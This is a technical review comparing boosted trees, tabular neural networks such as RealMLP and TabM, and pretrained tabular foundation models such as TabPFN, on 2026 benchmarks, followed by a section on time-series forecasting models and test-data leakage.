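The strongest claim for networks came from Kadra and colleagues, whose plain networks beat XGBoost on 26 datasets, lost on 12 and tied on 2. They searched over 13 techniques, most of which limit overfitting, for example by switching off random units during training. Grinsztajn and colleagues accepted that adding such techniques to their own search might have closed the gap. But they objected that the 40 datasets included games with exact rules, on which the networks did especially well. On a dataset of jungle chess positions, for instance, the network scored 97.5% and XGBoost 87.3%. At least five of the 26 wins came from board games and image collections, but without those five the network would still lead by 21 to 12.

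Later designs needed less searching. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, introduced RealMLP, an MLP with three hidden layers and a long list of small improvements. Several of them address the weaknesses described above:

- To handle extreme values, RealMLP measures each value's distance from the column's median, divides it by the spread of the middle half of the column, and squeezes the result *x* with the formula *x*/√(1 + (*x*/3)²). A value of 1 becomes 0.95, while a value of 100 becomes just under 3.
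- To make sharp changes easier to learn, it feeds each number through a set of waves, so that two nearly equal incomes can look quite different to the next layer.
- To reduce the effect of useless columns, it multiplies each column by its own adjustable factor before mixing them. This also gives the network a reason to treat the original columns differently from their mixtures.

RealMLP's developers chose its design and default settings on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others. Using separate datasets guards against the problem Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had found, where deep learning models did better on the datasets from their own papers than on others. On tables with 1,000 to 500,000 rows, RealMLP was competitive with boosted trees.

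Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, took a different route. Since boosted trees are ensembles, their lead over a single network may partly reflect the benefit of combining models. TabM is one network that imitates 32 MLPs and averages their predictions. Its members share most of their weights, and each has only a few of its own. If *W* is the shared table of weights in a layer, member *i* computes

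*s*ᵢ ⊙ (*W*(*r*ᵢ ⊙ *x*)) + *b*ᵢ

where *x* is the layer's input, ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and *r*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the member's own lists. In a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, each additional member adds 1,536 numbers to about 263,000.

The members of TabM's ensemble overfit and predict poorly on their own, but their average is accurate. Sharing weights among them worked better than training 32 separate MLPs side by side, apparently because it limits overfitting. On 46 datasets, TabM outperformed earlier networks for tables and competed easily with boosted trees. This suggests that some of the trees' old advantage came from being ensembles, which the experiments with smoothing, useless columns and rotation didn't test separately.

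### Which explanations depend on random starting weights?

Ng's result on rotational invariance covers multilayer networks only if their random starting weights favour no direction, as when every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. It doesn't apply to a pretrained network, whose starting weights may already favour some directions. It also doesn't apply to some networks trained from scratch, such as the FT-Transformer, which gives each column its own vector before mixing the columns, and RealMLP, which scales each column by its own factor.

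To the extent that the weakness with useless columns follows from rotational invariance, it too is limited to networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network could still handle such columns badly, but showing this would require separate evidence.

The preference for smooth patterns is the only one of the three that may apply to neural networks in general. It arises from how networks learn, and the FT-Transformer seemed to share it, since smoothing the labels barely affected any of the networks tested. But it is only a tendency. Gorishniy and colleagues made artificial labels by blending the output of 30 random decision trees with that of a random neural network. As they increased the trees' share, the ResNet fell far behind CatBoost, but the FT-Transformer remained competitive throughout, even though it was also trained from scratch. Pretraining can also help, because a network that has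 seen many tables with sharp steps can learn to expect them.

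## How networks pretrained on artificial tables make predictions

A network trained from scratch on 1,000 loans has only those loans to learn from. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proposed doing most of the learning beforehand, on tables generated by a computer program. They called the result a prior-data fitted network (PFN). A trained PFN takes a real table, including its known labels, as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. Most tabular foundation models are based on this idea.

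### Training on made-up tables

1. A program draws a random rule for producing data.
2. It uses the rule to generate a table of features and labels.
3. It hides the labels of some rows.
4. The network receives the whole table and assigns probabilities to the possible values of each hidden label.
5. The computer compares these probabilities with the true labels, adjusts the weights slightly, and starts again with a new rule.

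Each new table follows a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help. To reduce its error, the network has to get better at working out an unfamiliar rule from labelled rows, so in effect it learns a general method for learning from tables.

The best-known PFN is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, which was trained on about 100 million tables generated using structural causal models, networks of variables in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The program first draws a random diagram of which variables influence which. It then feeds random numbers into the starting points and passes them along the arrows, transforming them with small neural networks, decision trees and other functions and adding noise. Finally, it picks some variables as features and one as the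 label, and may distort columns or delete entries. The columns have no names or real-world meaning. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

### Why the output is a Bayesian prediction

Suppose the program uses only one kind of rule, that a loan defaults if the borrower's income is below a threshold. It draws the threshold at random between $20,000 and $100,000, independently of the incomes. The trained network then receives five real loans. Borrowers earning $28,000 and $35,000 defaulted, and those earning $52,000, $64,000 and $90,000 repaid. The threshold must be between $35,000 and $52,000, and every value in that range is equally likely. A new applicant earning $40,000 will default if the threshold is above $40,000. The probability of that is 12/17, or about 71%.

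Nobody programs this calculation into the network. It follows from the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *D* is the set of labelled rows, *x* is another row's features, *y* is that row's hidden label, and *q* is the probability the network gave to that label. The average covers all the tables the program can generate. Confident mistakes produce large losses because −log *q* grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

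Among generated tables that contain these five loans and this applicant, the applicant defaults in 12 out of 17. If the network's answer is *q*, its average loss on them is

−(12/17) log *q* − (5/17) log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.69 for an answer of 50%, 0.61 for 71% and 0.92 for 95%. It is lowest at exactly *q* = 12/17.

The same argument works for any table and any set of rules. Let *p* be the true distribution of the hidden label among all generated tables that look the same otherwise. The average loss on these tables is

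−Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the network can't affect it. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs *p* for every table. In Bayesian statistics, *p* is called the posterior predictive distribution:

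*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) *p*(*t* | *D*) d*t*

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of every possible rule *t*, weighting each rule by its probability given the labelled rows. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for most interesting collections of rules. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) avoid the calculation because training them only requires a program that can generate tables.

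The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent *p* and that training finds the best weights. To test how close a real network gets, Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact answer is known. The network's predictions were almost identical to the exact answer and improved with more training tables. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match for a different statistical problem, estimating many related quantities at once.

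Even a perfect PFN's accuracy is limited by its prior, the set of rules the program can draw and how often it draws each one. If the program had drawn only thresholds that were multiples of $25,000, only $50,000 would fit the five loans. The network would then predict with certainty that the $40,000 applicant would default, which would be wrong if the real threshold were $38,000.

### Attention across rows and columns

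PFNs for tables are usually transformers, whose central operation is attention. A vector, or list of numbers, represents each item in the input. Attention updates an item's vector by scoring how relevant every other item is to that item, converting the scores into weights that add up to 1, and using the weighted average of the other items' information.

In its last step, *TabPFN-3* (2026) predicts a new row's class by a weighted vote among the labelled rows. For example, if two defaulted loans get weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and the repaid loans share the other 0.3, the predicted probability of default is 70%. This resembles the nearest-neighbour method, except that the network has learned its measure of similarity from its training tables.

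*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version of the network, which used one vector per row, so attention compared whole rows. The 2025 version has a vector for every cell and alternates between attention within rows and attention within columns. In a table of loan applicants, one step relates an applicant's income to the same applicant's loan size and job, and the next relates it to other applicants' incomes. With this design, the order of the rows and columns doesn't affect the network's predictions.

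Attention across rows takes a lot of computation because it compares every row with every other row. A model that uses one vector per cell repeats this for each column, or for each small group of columns in some versions. A table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns needs up to 100 × 10,000², or 10 billion, comparisons per layer. With a million rows, that becomes 100 trillion.

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *TabICL*, reduced the cost by summarising the table before comparing rows:

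1. In each column, 128 summary vectors collect information from the labelled rows, and each cell then draws on the summaries. The cost is proportional to the number of rows, not its square.
2. Attention across the columns condenses each row into one vector of 512 numbers.
3. A final transformer compares the rows, now with one vector each, and predicts the missing labels.

For the table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the third stage needs 100 million comparisons per layer, and adding columns doesn't increase that number. TabICL was trained on tables with up to 60,000 rows and can handle about 500,000.

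TabICL can lose information when it summarises a row, because it recognises columns by the distribution of their values and can confuse columns whose distributions are identical. In one test dataset, about a balance scale, all four columns take the same five values equally often, and an early version of the network gave many different rows the same vector. Qu and colleagues fixed this by marking each column's position. This made the predictions depend on column order again, so they averaged them over several orders.

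### From 1,000 rows to a million

TabPFN-3 adopted TabICL's three stages in May 2026. It processes rows in batches to save memory, and stores the results for the labelled rows so it doesn't have to repeat that work for every prediction. One pass over a million labelled rows takes about 107 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and each prediction then takes a few milliseconds at most. The computation needed to compare rows still grows with the square of the number of rows.

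| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Weights | How it represents the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million | one vector per row |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million | one vector per cell |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million | one vector per group of cells |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53–58 million | summarised columns, then one vector per row |
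| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million | as in TabPFN-3 |

These sizes are the developers' recommendations, and larger tables may still work. The 2026 review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* puts the limit for TabPFN-2.5 at 50,000 rows. TabPFN-3 can handle more columns when a table has fewer rows, with 2,000 columns at 100,000 rows or 20,000 columns at 1,000 rows. Its developers warn that condensing each row early can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and columns.

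The first version of TabPFN only did classification and needed clean numerical data. Version 2 also does regression and accepts categorical data and missing values. For regression, it divides the range of possible answers into bins and gives each bin a probability, so it can predict that a house will probably sell for either about $300,000 or about $500,000, but not for something in between.

### Which artificial tables work best?

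Developers usually release a new generator together with a new network, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network separately on each of 11 sources of tables, nine artificial and two real. Each source supplied 250,000 prediction problems with up to 512 rows and 16 columns. They tested the networks on 16 real classification datasets. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

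| Source of training tables | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal models with neural networks | 0.864 |
| Causal models with decision trees | 0.836 |
| Causal models with a mixture of both | 0.865 |
| Nearest-neighbour rules | 0.846 |
| Real tables, predicting a random column | 0.844 |
| Real tables, predicting the usual label | 0.781 |

The best artificial source reached 0.866, barely above the mixture, and no source was best on every criterion. Artificial tables did not have to resemble real ones to be useful. Those made with nearest-neighbour rules were among the least similar on standard statistics but worked about as well as the real tables.

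The variety of prediction problems seems to matter more. Both real sources used the same datasets, but training on the usual labels scored 0.781, while training on randomly chosen target columns, which turned each dataset into many different problems, scored 0.844. The usual labels might have done better with a much larger collection of real tables.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) also kept the network and computing budget fixed in *Shaping the Prior*. They argue that most artificial tables are too tidy, so their generator adds missing values, extreme values, and differences between the labelled rows and the rows to predict. For example, some columns predict the label well in the labelled rows but poorly, or in the opposite direction, in the others, so a network that relies on them makes mistakes. Mixing several kinds of rule, making the data messier, and adding these differences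 between rows each improved results on real tables, and none could substitute for the others.

Outsiders can't check whether these lessons hold for many of the leading models. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026), which compares generators, covers only four models because the training data of others could not be reconstructed well enough. Even the reconstruction for Mitra, one of the four, relies on guesses for some numerical settings.

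### What Mitra-v2 and LimiX-2 changed

*Mitra* (2025), from Amazon, combined causal models with tree-based generators. Most of these generators fit a decision tree or an ensemble of trees to random data, then use it to label new random rows. In *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the 12-layer network but trained it on larger and more varied tables, raising the maximum from 512 labelled rows and 16 columns to 5,120 and 50. They also added a version of a generator from Bouadi and colleagues that mixes kinds of rule within one table, so one column might depend on others through a decision tree and another through a smooth curve. This generator and the older causal models each supply 35% of the training tables, and five tree-based generators supply the rest.

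Changing these percentages made little difference. This is consistent with the evidence for variety, since a network may benefit from seeing a kind of rule even if how often it appears matters little. Tao and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of each change separately. Simply training for longer didn't help. Mitra-v2's standard configuration briefly trains eight copies of the network on each real table and combines their predictions, so its weights don't stay fixed.

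A standard PFN learns *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the distribution of the label given the features. *LimiX-2* (2026), from Stable AI and Tsinghua University, aims to learn *p*(*x*, *y* | *D*), the joint distribution of both. Its training hides single cells, whole columns or blocks of cells in the test rows, and the network has to reconstruct them as well as the label. In the loan table, it might have to estimate an applicant's income from the loan size and job. Like choosing a random column to predict, this produces more training problems from each table.

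LimiX-2 can therefore use the same network to fill in missing entries. It keeps a separate vector for every cell instead of condensing rows, because it may have to predict any cell. It is also larger than its predecessor and uses a broader generator, so its results don't show how much the new training task contributed.

### What happened to the trees' advantage?

Networks trained from scratch fell behind trees partly because they handled sharp steps and uninformative columns poorly. Pretraining can address both problems. When Hollmann and colleagues tested methods on simple curves, an ordinary neural network did badly on a step function, but TabPFN v2 approximated it well and also handled smooth curves. They also report that TabPFN v2 copes well with uninformative columns. Its training tables included such problems.

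So the network learned much of the missing inductive bias from artificial data. In a comparison by Türkmen and colleagues, causal models built with neural networks produced better training data than those built with decision trees, which suggests that the network did more than learn to imitate trees.

Some of the bias still comes from the network's design. *TabPFN-3.5* gives the network each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. Taking the logarithm of incomes doesn't change their ranks, so the network gains some of the trees' resistance to skewed columns. People also design the generators, and they can sometimes fix a weakness by changing them. For example, TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly oscillating patterns, and its developers corrected this in TabPFN-3 by improving the oscillations in the artificial tables.

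## Which methods lead on tables in 2026

By October 2026, pretrained networks held the top places on the two main public leaderboards for tabular data. For the older one, TabArena, Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, and others came from images, followed an exact formula, or had no real prediction task behind them. Each table also needed 500 to 250,000 training rows and a use for which a random train-test split makes sense. Only 12 tables from the 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues passed, and only one of the 11 that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had used. Much of the older debate therefore rested on data that didn't meet these standards.

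The first TabArena results, from 2025, covered 16 models. CatBoost came first with tuning alone, but blending several tuned versions of each method put TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP ahead of it. TabPFN v2, a pretrained network, won by a large margin on the 33 tables small enough for it, which had up to 10,000 training rows. A blend of all the models did better than any single model, and Erickson and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for models that work well together instead of arguing over whether trees or networks are better. They suspected that practitioners stuck with trees mainly because the software for neural networks was worse.

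### The standings in October 2026

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) introduced three pretrained networks from Nvidia. On 19 October 2026 the largest, Kumo Tabular-L, ranked first among TabArena's 97 single-model entries with an Elo of 1962. LimiX-2 was at 1952, and the two beat each other about equally often, so it is unclear which pretrained model is best. Their lead over trees is much clearer, since even the smallest Kumo model scored more than 300 points above the best tuned and blended trees and should therefore beat them at least 85% of the time.

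*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for more methods, also from October. TabFM comes from Google and Causilo from the company Nums AI.

| Method | Kind | TabArena Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | pretrained | 1781 | 6.6% |
| Causilo | pretrained | 1780 | 9.1% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | pretrained | 1577 | 13.0% |
| LightGBM, tuned and blended | trees | 1411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and blended | trees | 1359 | 17.8% |

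LightGBM was about 550 points behind Kumo Tabular-L, although the two ratings come from separate snapshots, so the figure is approximate.

Unlike Elo, improvability measures how far a method trails the best one. A method's improvability on a table is (*e* − *e*\*)/*e*, where *e* is its error and *e*\* is the lowest error of any method. Switching from LightGBM to the best method for each table would have cut the error by about 17% on average. So trees lose on most of these tables, but usually by a moderate amount.

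### BeyondArena's larger and harder tables

TabArena has only two tables with more than 100,000 rows. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, which covers a wider range of sizes and adds temporal and grouped splits. Its 142 datasets, selected from 1,128 candidates, have between about 100 and a million training rows. The 21 temporal datasets are split at several cut-off dates, with models trained on everything before each date and tested on a period after it.

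The first results compared 11 models. Three were pretrained (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) and ran with their default settings. The other eight were CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost, two kinds of tree ensemble without boosting, RealMLP, TabM and a linear model. These ran with 25 random combinations of settings, and with blending.

On half of the datasets, at least one pretrained model clearly beat all the models that weren't pretrained, and on another 20% at least one matched the best of them. The pretrained models clearly lost on the remaining 42. On the 120 datasets with up to 100,000 training rows, they matched or beat the others on most kinds of data, but they trailed on the 22 larger datasets.

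Part of that initial gap was artificial, because TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on the larger tables and the leaderboard gave them the score of an untuned random forest on those tables. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, which can process such tables, and both still fell far behind.

#### Separating size from other properties

Pretrained models also seemed to do badly on temporal splits, on tables with many columns, and on columns with many categories. But datasets with these properties are often large. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others.

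An invented example shows how this can mislead. If the best pretrained model always ranked second on smaller tables and sixth on larger ones, whatever the split, its average rank would be about 4.3 on temporal datasets (0.57 × 6 + 0.43 × 2) and about 2.3 on the others (0.08 × 6 + 0.92 × 2). The model would appear to rank two places worse on temporal data, even though only table size affected its rank.

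To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the rank of the best pretrained model from all these properties at once. In simplified form:

rank = *a* + *b*₁ × (over 100,000 rows) + *b*₂ × (grouped) + *b*₃ × (temporal) + *b*₄ × (many columns) + …

Each property in brackets is 1 if the dataset has it and 0 if not. The coefficient *b*₃, for example, estimates how much a temporal split changes the rank among datasets that are otherwise alike. Only the coefficients for size and grouping were statistically significant. However, only about nine temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer, so the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect of a temporal split.

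#### Predictions for a new hospital

Suppose a model is trained on patient records from 20 hospitals to predict which patients will return within a month. A random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test data, so the model can exploit local quirks, such as a laboratory that gives slightly high readings or a hospital that takes the sickest patients in its region. These quirks don't help it predict returns at a 21st hospital. A grouped split tests how the model would do at a new hospital by holding out every patient from some of the 20. In tasks like this, BeyondArena also removes the column that identifies the hospital, so that models can't memorise it.

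Splitting a dataset the wrong way can change how the models rank. Random splits on two of the grouped datasets reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of models on one dataset and a fifth on the other.

Pretrained models probably do worse on new groups partly because the labelled rows and the rows to predict usually come from the same source in their artificial training tables. TabPFN-3's training includes some tasks in which the sources differ. BeyondArena may also slightly exaggerate the problem, because TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better on grouped data without the benchmark's standard preparation of the tables.

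### Do pretrained models beat trees on a million rows?

*TabPFN-3*, from May 2026, reports that TabPFN-3 outperformed XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows, even when those three were tuned for eight hours. A month later, *Beyond IID* found the same network far behind on large tables, but the two tests differed in several ways.

| | TabPFN-3's developers | BeyondArena |
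|---|---|---|
| Large datasets | 13, chosen internally | 22, from a public benchmark |
| Columns | up to 200 | over 100 in about 18 of the 22 |
| Splits | temporal for the 4 regression datasets | temporal for about 12 of the 22 |
| Tuning of rivals | 8 hours | 25 random settings, then blending |
| Main rivals | boosted trees, TabICLv2 | boosted trees, RealMLP, TabM |

The number of columns probably matters more to TabPFN-3's win than poor tuning of the trees. TabPFN-3 condenses rows early, which can become a bottleneck when a table is both long and wide, and its developers deliberately limited their large-table test to 200 columns. Eight hours of tuning is a serious effort for the trees, though it may not cover many settings on a million rows. BeyondArena also included RealMLP and TabM, which gain a lot from tuning and blending and may be harder to beat than trees.

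The developers' claim has some support from TALENT, an older public benchmark, where TabPFN-3 again had the best average rank on 14 datasets of similar length. So a pretrained model can beat well-tuned trees on long tables with few columns. BeyondArena covers a broader mix of large tables, and its results show that pretrained models were not yet a safe default for them in mid-2026.

Some of the same people worked on both studies. Four of BeyondArena's ten authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, and others helped create TabICLv2 and RealMLP. The unfavorable results on large tables are more credible because Prior Labs had no commercial reason to publish them. The favorable results on smaller tables warrant more caution, but anyone can download the benchmark's code and rerun it.

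### Progress since June

Newer models have changed BeyondArena's overall ranking. In the October ratings from Cheng and colleagues, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, two of the pretrained models in the June comparison, scored 1176 and 1170, barely above tuned and blended LightGBM at 1150. TabPFN-3.5 scored about 1377 and Kumo Tabular-L about 1430. Kumo Tabular-L's lead of about 280 points over LightGBM means it would win about 83% of comparisons between the two. The highest-rated method without pretraining was RealMLP, a conventional neural network rather than a tree ensemble.

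An overall lead on BeyondArena is weak evidence of performance on the hard cases, because most of its tables are small enough to suit pretrained models and have random splits. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo Tabular's worst ranks were on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. The artificial tables used to train the model had at most 60,000 rows. On real tables with more than 200,000 rows, each pass through the network uses only a sample of 200,000, whereas boosted trees can learn from every row.

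### Results from other benchmarks

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested far more datasets but checked each one less. It collected 8,558 public datasets, screened them with a language model and automatic rules, and kept 3,030. TabPFN v2 could process 1,815 of these. TabPFN v2 came first on 34.5% of those 1,815, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%.

This near-tie partly reflects how Jiang and colleagues scored the methods. They counted only the best score from each family on each dataset, which favored trees and conventional networks because those families included several methods each. TabPFN v2 was the only model of its kind in the comparison, yet it had the best average rank of any single model. They ran all methods without tuning, and much stronger pretrained models have appeared since.

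In this large collection, trees did best on tables with more skewed columns, as McElfresh and colleagues had found with fewer datasets. When Jiang and colleagues drew random subsets of fewer than 50 datasets from the collection, the rankings varied widely, and a tree method or a conventional network sometimes came first. TabArena has only 51 tables, so close placings on it mean little, but the gap between its leaders and the trees is well outside the margins of error.

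Results on biomedical data are more even. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 94 datasets from areas such as health records, genetics and drug discovery. Pretrained models were among the top five on 88 of the datasets, and tree-based models on 57. But the ten models with the best average ranks, which included CatBoost and LightGBM, did not differ significantly from one another. The study came out in November but used older pretrained models, such as TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, so it doesn't show whether the October leaders would have clearly outperformed the others.

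The evidence for pretrained models is most consistent in random-split classification. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that recent pretrained models had an overall win rate of about 83% on TabBench V2, a random-split classification benchmark from the French company Neuralk AI.

### Speed, memory and licences

A company that scores millions of transactions may care more about prediction speed than about a slightly lower error. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues measured median times per 1,000 rows. The training times below cover only the final fit, after any tuning.

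| Model | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.2 s | 0.02 s |
| CatBoost | 3.9 s | 0.05 s |
| TabM | 23.8 s | 0.42 s |
| TabICLv2 | 1.4 s | 24.2 s |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 3.5 s | 70.7 s |

TabICLv2 took over 1,000 times as long as LightGBM to make predictions. A fitted tree ensemble only checks a few conditions in each tree, whereas a pretrained network has to process the labelled table again unless it has stored its earlier results. The difference is smaller for big batches because the time spent processing the table is spread over more predictions.

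About 95% of the computing time in TabBioMed went on tuning and refitting models, which a pretrained network can often do without. For a one-off analysis of a small table, a pretrained network may therefore take less computing time than trees and be more accurate, but trees have the advantage when one model makes predictions all day.

Newer networks are much faster. In *Meet TabPFN-3.5*, Prior Labs advertises 0.5 seconds per 1,000 rows without stored results, and 0.17 seconds for a faster version. Kumo Tabular-L makes predictions about 36 times as fast as LimiX-2 on the same hardware. But these networks generally need a graphics card, while boosted trees run well on ordinary processors.

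Storing earlier results saves time but uses memory. For a million labelled rows, TabPFN-3 needs about 7 gigabytes for each configuration of the network, and it averages eight configurations by default. To avoid this, its developers also offer a way to train a small tree ensemble or MLP to imitate TabPFN-3 on one dataset. The copy runs on an ordinary processor, takes less than a millisecond per prediction and keeps most of the accuracy. It also suits firms whose regulators require a familiar type of model, since they could keep using trees while benefiting from a pretrained network.

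Licences are becoming less of an obstacle. TabPFN-3's licence allows research and internal evaluation, and its developers sell access to stronger versions. Nvidia released Kumo Tabular's weights and training code under open licences, so businesses can now run a leading model themselves.

### Where trees still lead

Boosted trees no longer lead on average on tables with up to 100,000 rows and random splits, though they still win on some datasets. Above 100,000 rows, tuned trees and conventional networks were ahead in June 2026. They remain the safer choice for tables that are both this large and wide, and for predictions about groups missing from the training data, such as new hospitals or customers. The newest pretrained models have narrowed the gap on large tables and new groups, but these are still their weakest areas. A temporal split is not a clear reason to prefer trees unless the table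 is also large.

The most secure advantage of tree-based models is how little compute they need to make a prediction. They are hard to beat when a system needs millions of fast predictions on ordinary processors, even on tables where a pretrained network would be more accurate.

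## Forecasting time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. Forecasters predict the next values, often 12 or more at once, and call the number of steps ahead the horizon. The order of the values carries much of the information, which is not the case in a table. A series can also be very short, since ten years of monthly sales give only 120 values. Neural networks compete here mostly with statistical formulas older than boosted trees.

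### Three simple methods

The seasonal naive method repeats the value from one season earlier. Its forecast for next December is last December's sales.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the series' level and updates it after each new value:

new level = *α* × latest value + (1 − *α*) × old level

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old values lose their influence. Suppose the level starts at 100, *α* is 0.5, and sales over the next three months are 120, 100 and 130.

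1. After the first month, the level is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 = 110.
2. After the second, it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 110 = 105.
3. After the third, it is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 105 = 117.5.

The forecast for every later month is 117.5. Fuller versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern, and a program called AutoETS selects which version to use.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and its own recent forecast errors. It can remove a trend by modeling the changes between consecutive values instead of the values. Seasonal versions also use data from the same month in earlier years. Automatic ARIMA selects how many of these terms to include.

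The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a common measure of accuracy, divides the average size of a method's errors by the average size of a naive rule's errors on the past data. If a method misses by 6 units on average and the naive rule missed by 10, the MASE is 0.6.

### Competitions and a one-layer model

The best-known tests of forecasting methods are the M competitions, named after their founder, Spyros Makridakis. M4, in 2018, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat the organisers' benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up averaged several statistical forecasts and used boosted trees to choose the weights.

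Boosted trees did much better in M5, the 2020 competition to forecast Walmart's sales. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the leading results to boosted trees, training across many series at once, and extra information such as prices. M5 suited trees because trees handle tabular data well, and forecasters who use them turn the series into a table with columns for earlier values, the calendar and anything else that might help.

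In 2022 Zeng and colleagues compared several transformers built for long-range forecasting with a one-layer linear model, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. The linear model matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. Those transformers learned from scratch on each dataset, so we can't infer from this result how well a pretrained one would do.

### Networks pretrained on many series

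A time-series foundation model is pretrained on a broad collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe how their own models of this kind work:

1. The program rescales the series using its average and spread, so that sales in the millions and temperatures in the tens look alike to the network.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector.
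3. Attention relates each patch to earlier ones. Separate layers connect the series to others that might help, such as temperatures or planned promotions.
4. The network predicts several percentiles for each of the next 32 steps, which show how uncertain the forecast is.

Training uses a lopsided penalty for each percentile. For the 90th percentile, a prediction that is 10 units too low gets a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and one that is 10 units too high gets a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The average penalty is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. Developers usually train the models on a mixture of real and artificial series, whereas the original tabular models used only artificial tables.

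Two public benchmarks dominate the field. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, and fev-bench has 100, of which 42 come with extra information such as weather or promotions. Both measure errors relative to the seasonal naive method. Meyer, Sole and colleagues gave these standings in September 2026 for models used without further training:

| Model | Weights | GIFT-Eval error (MASE) | Error reduction on fev-bench |
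|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto-2.0 | 2.45 billion | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.698 | 47.3% |
| Seasonal naive | none | 1.000 | 0% |

The leading model is Google's TimesFM-3, announced on 31 August (Jain and Sen, 2026). The models have similar scores, and size matters less than one might expect. Systems that combine or fine-tune several models can do better. *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a GIFT-Eval error of 0.625 for one such system. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues also tested the forecasts of five general language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten datasets, and all five did worse on average than Chronos-2.

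Statistical methods trail the pretrained networks on these leaderboards. This would be enough to conclude that the networks are better forecasters for most purposes if the benchmark data were new to them.

### Test data in the training data

Forecasting benchmarks often use data that some of the models were trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. No single model had trained on all the other datasets, but few datasets remain for a fair comparison of all 22. Overlap can be missed when the same data have several names, and one collection of electricity data circulates under at least three. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that leaks of test data into training are harder to spot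 in numbers than in text.

A model can also gain an advantage that a real forecaster would not have if its training data includes related series from the period it is forecasting. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained a small transformer on seven stock indices and several hundred other series, then had it forecast the S&P 500, which was not in its training data. Its average error up to the start of May 2020 was about 190 points when the data for the seven indices included the 2020 crash, compared with 217 when that data stopped in December 2019.

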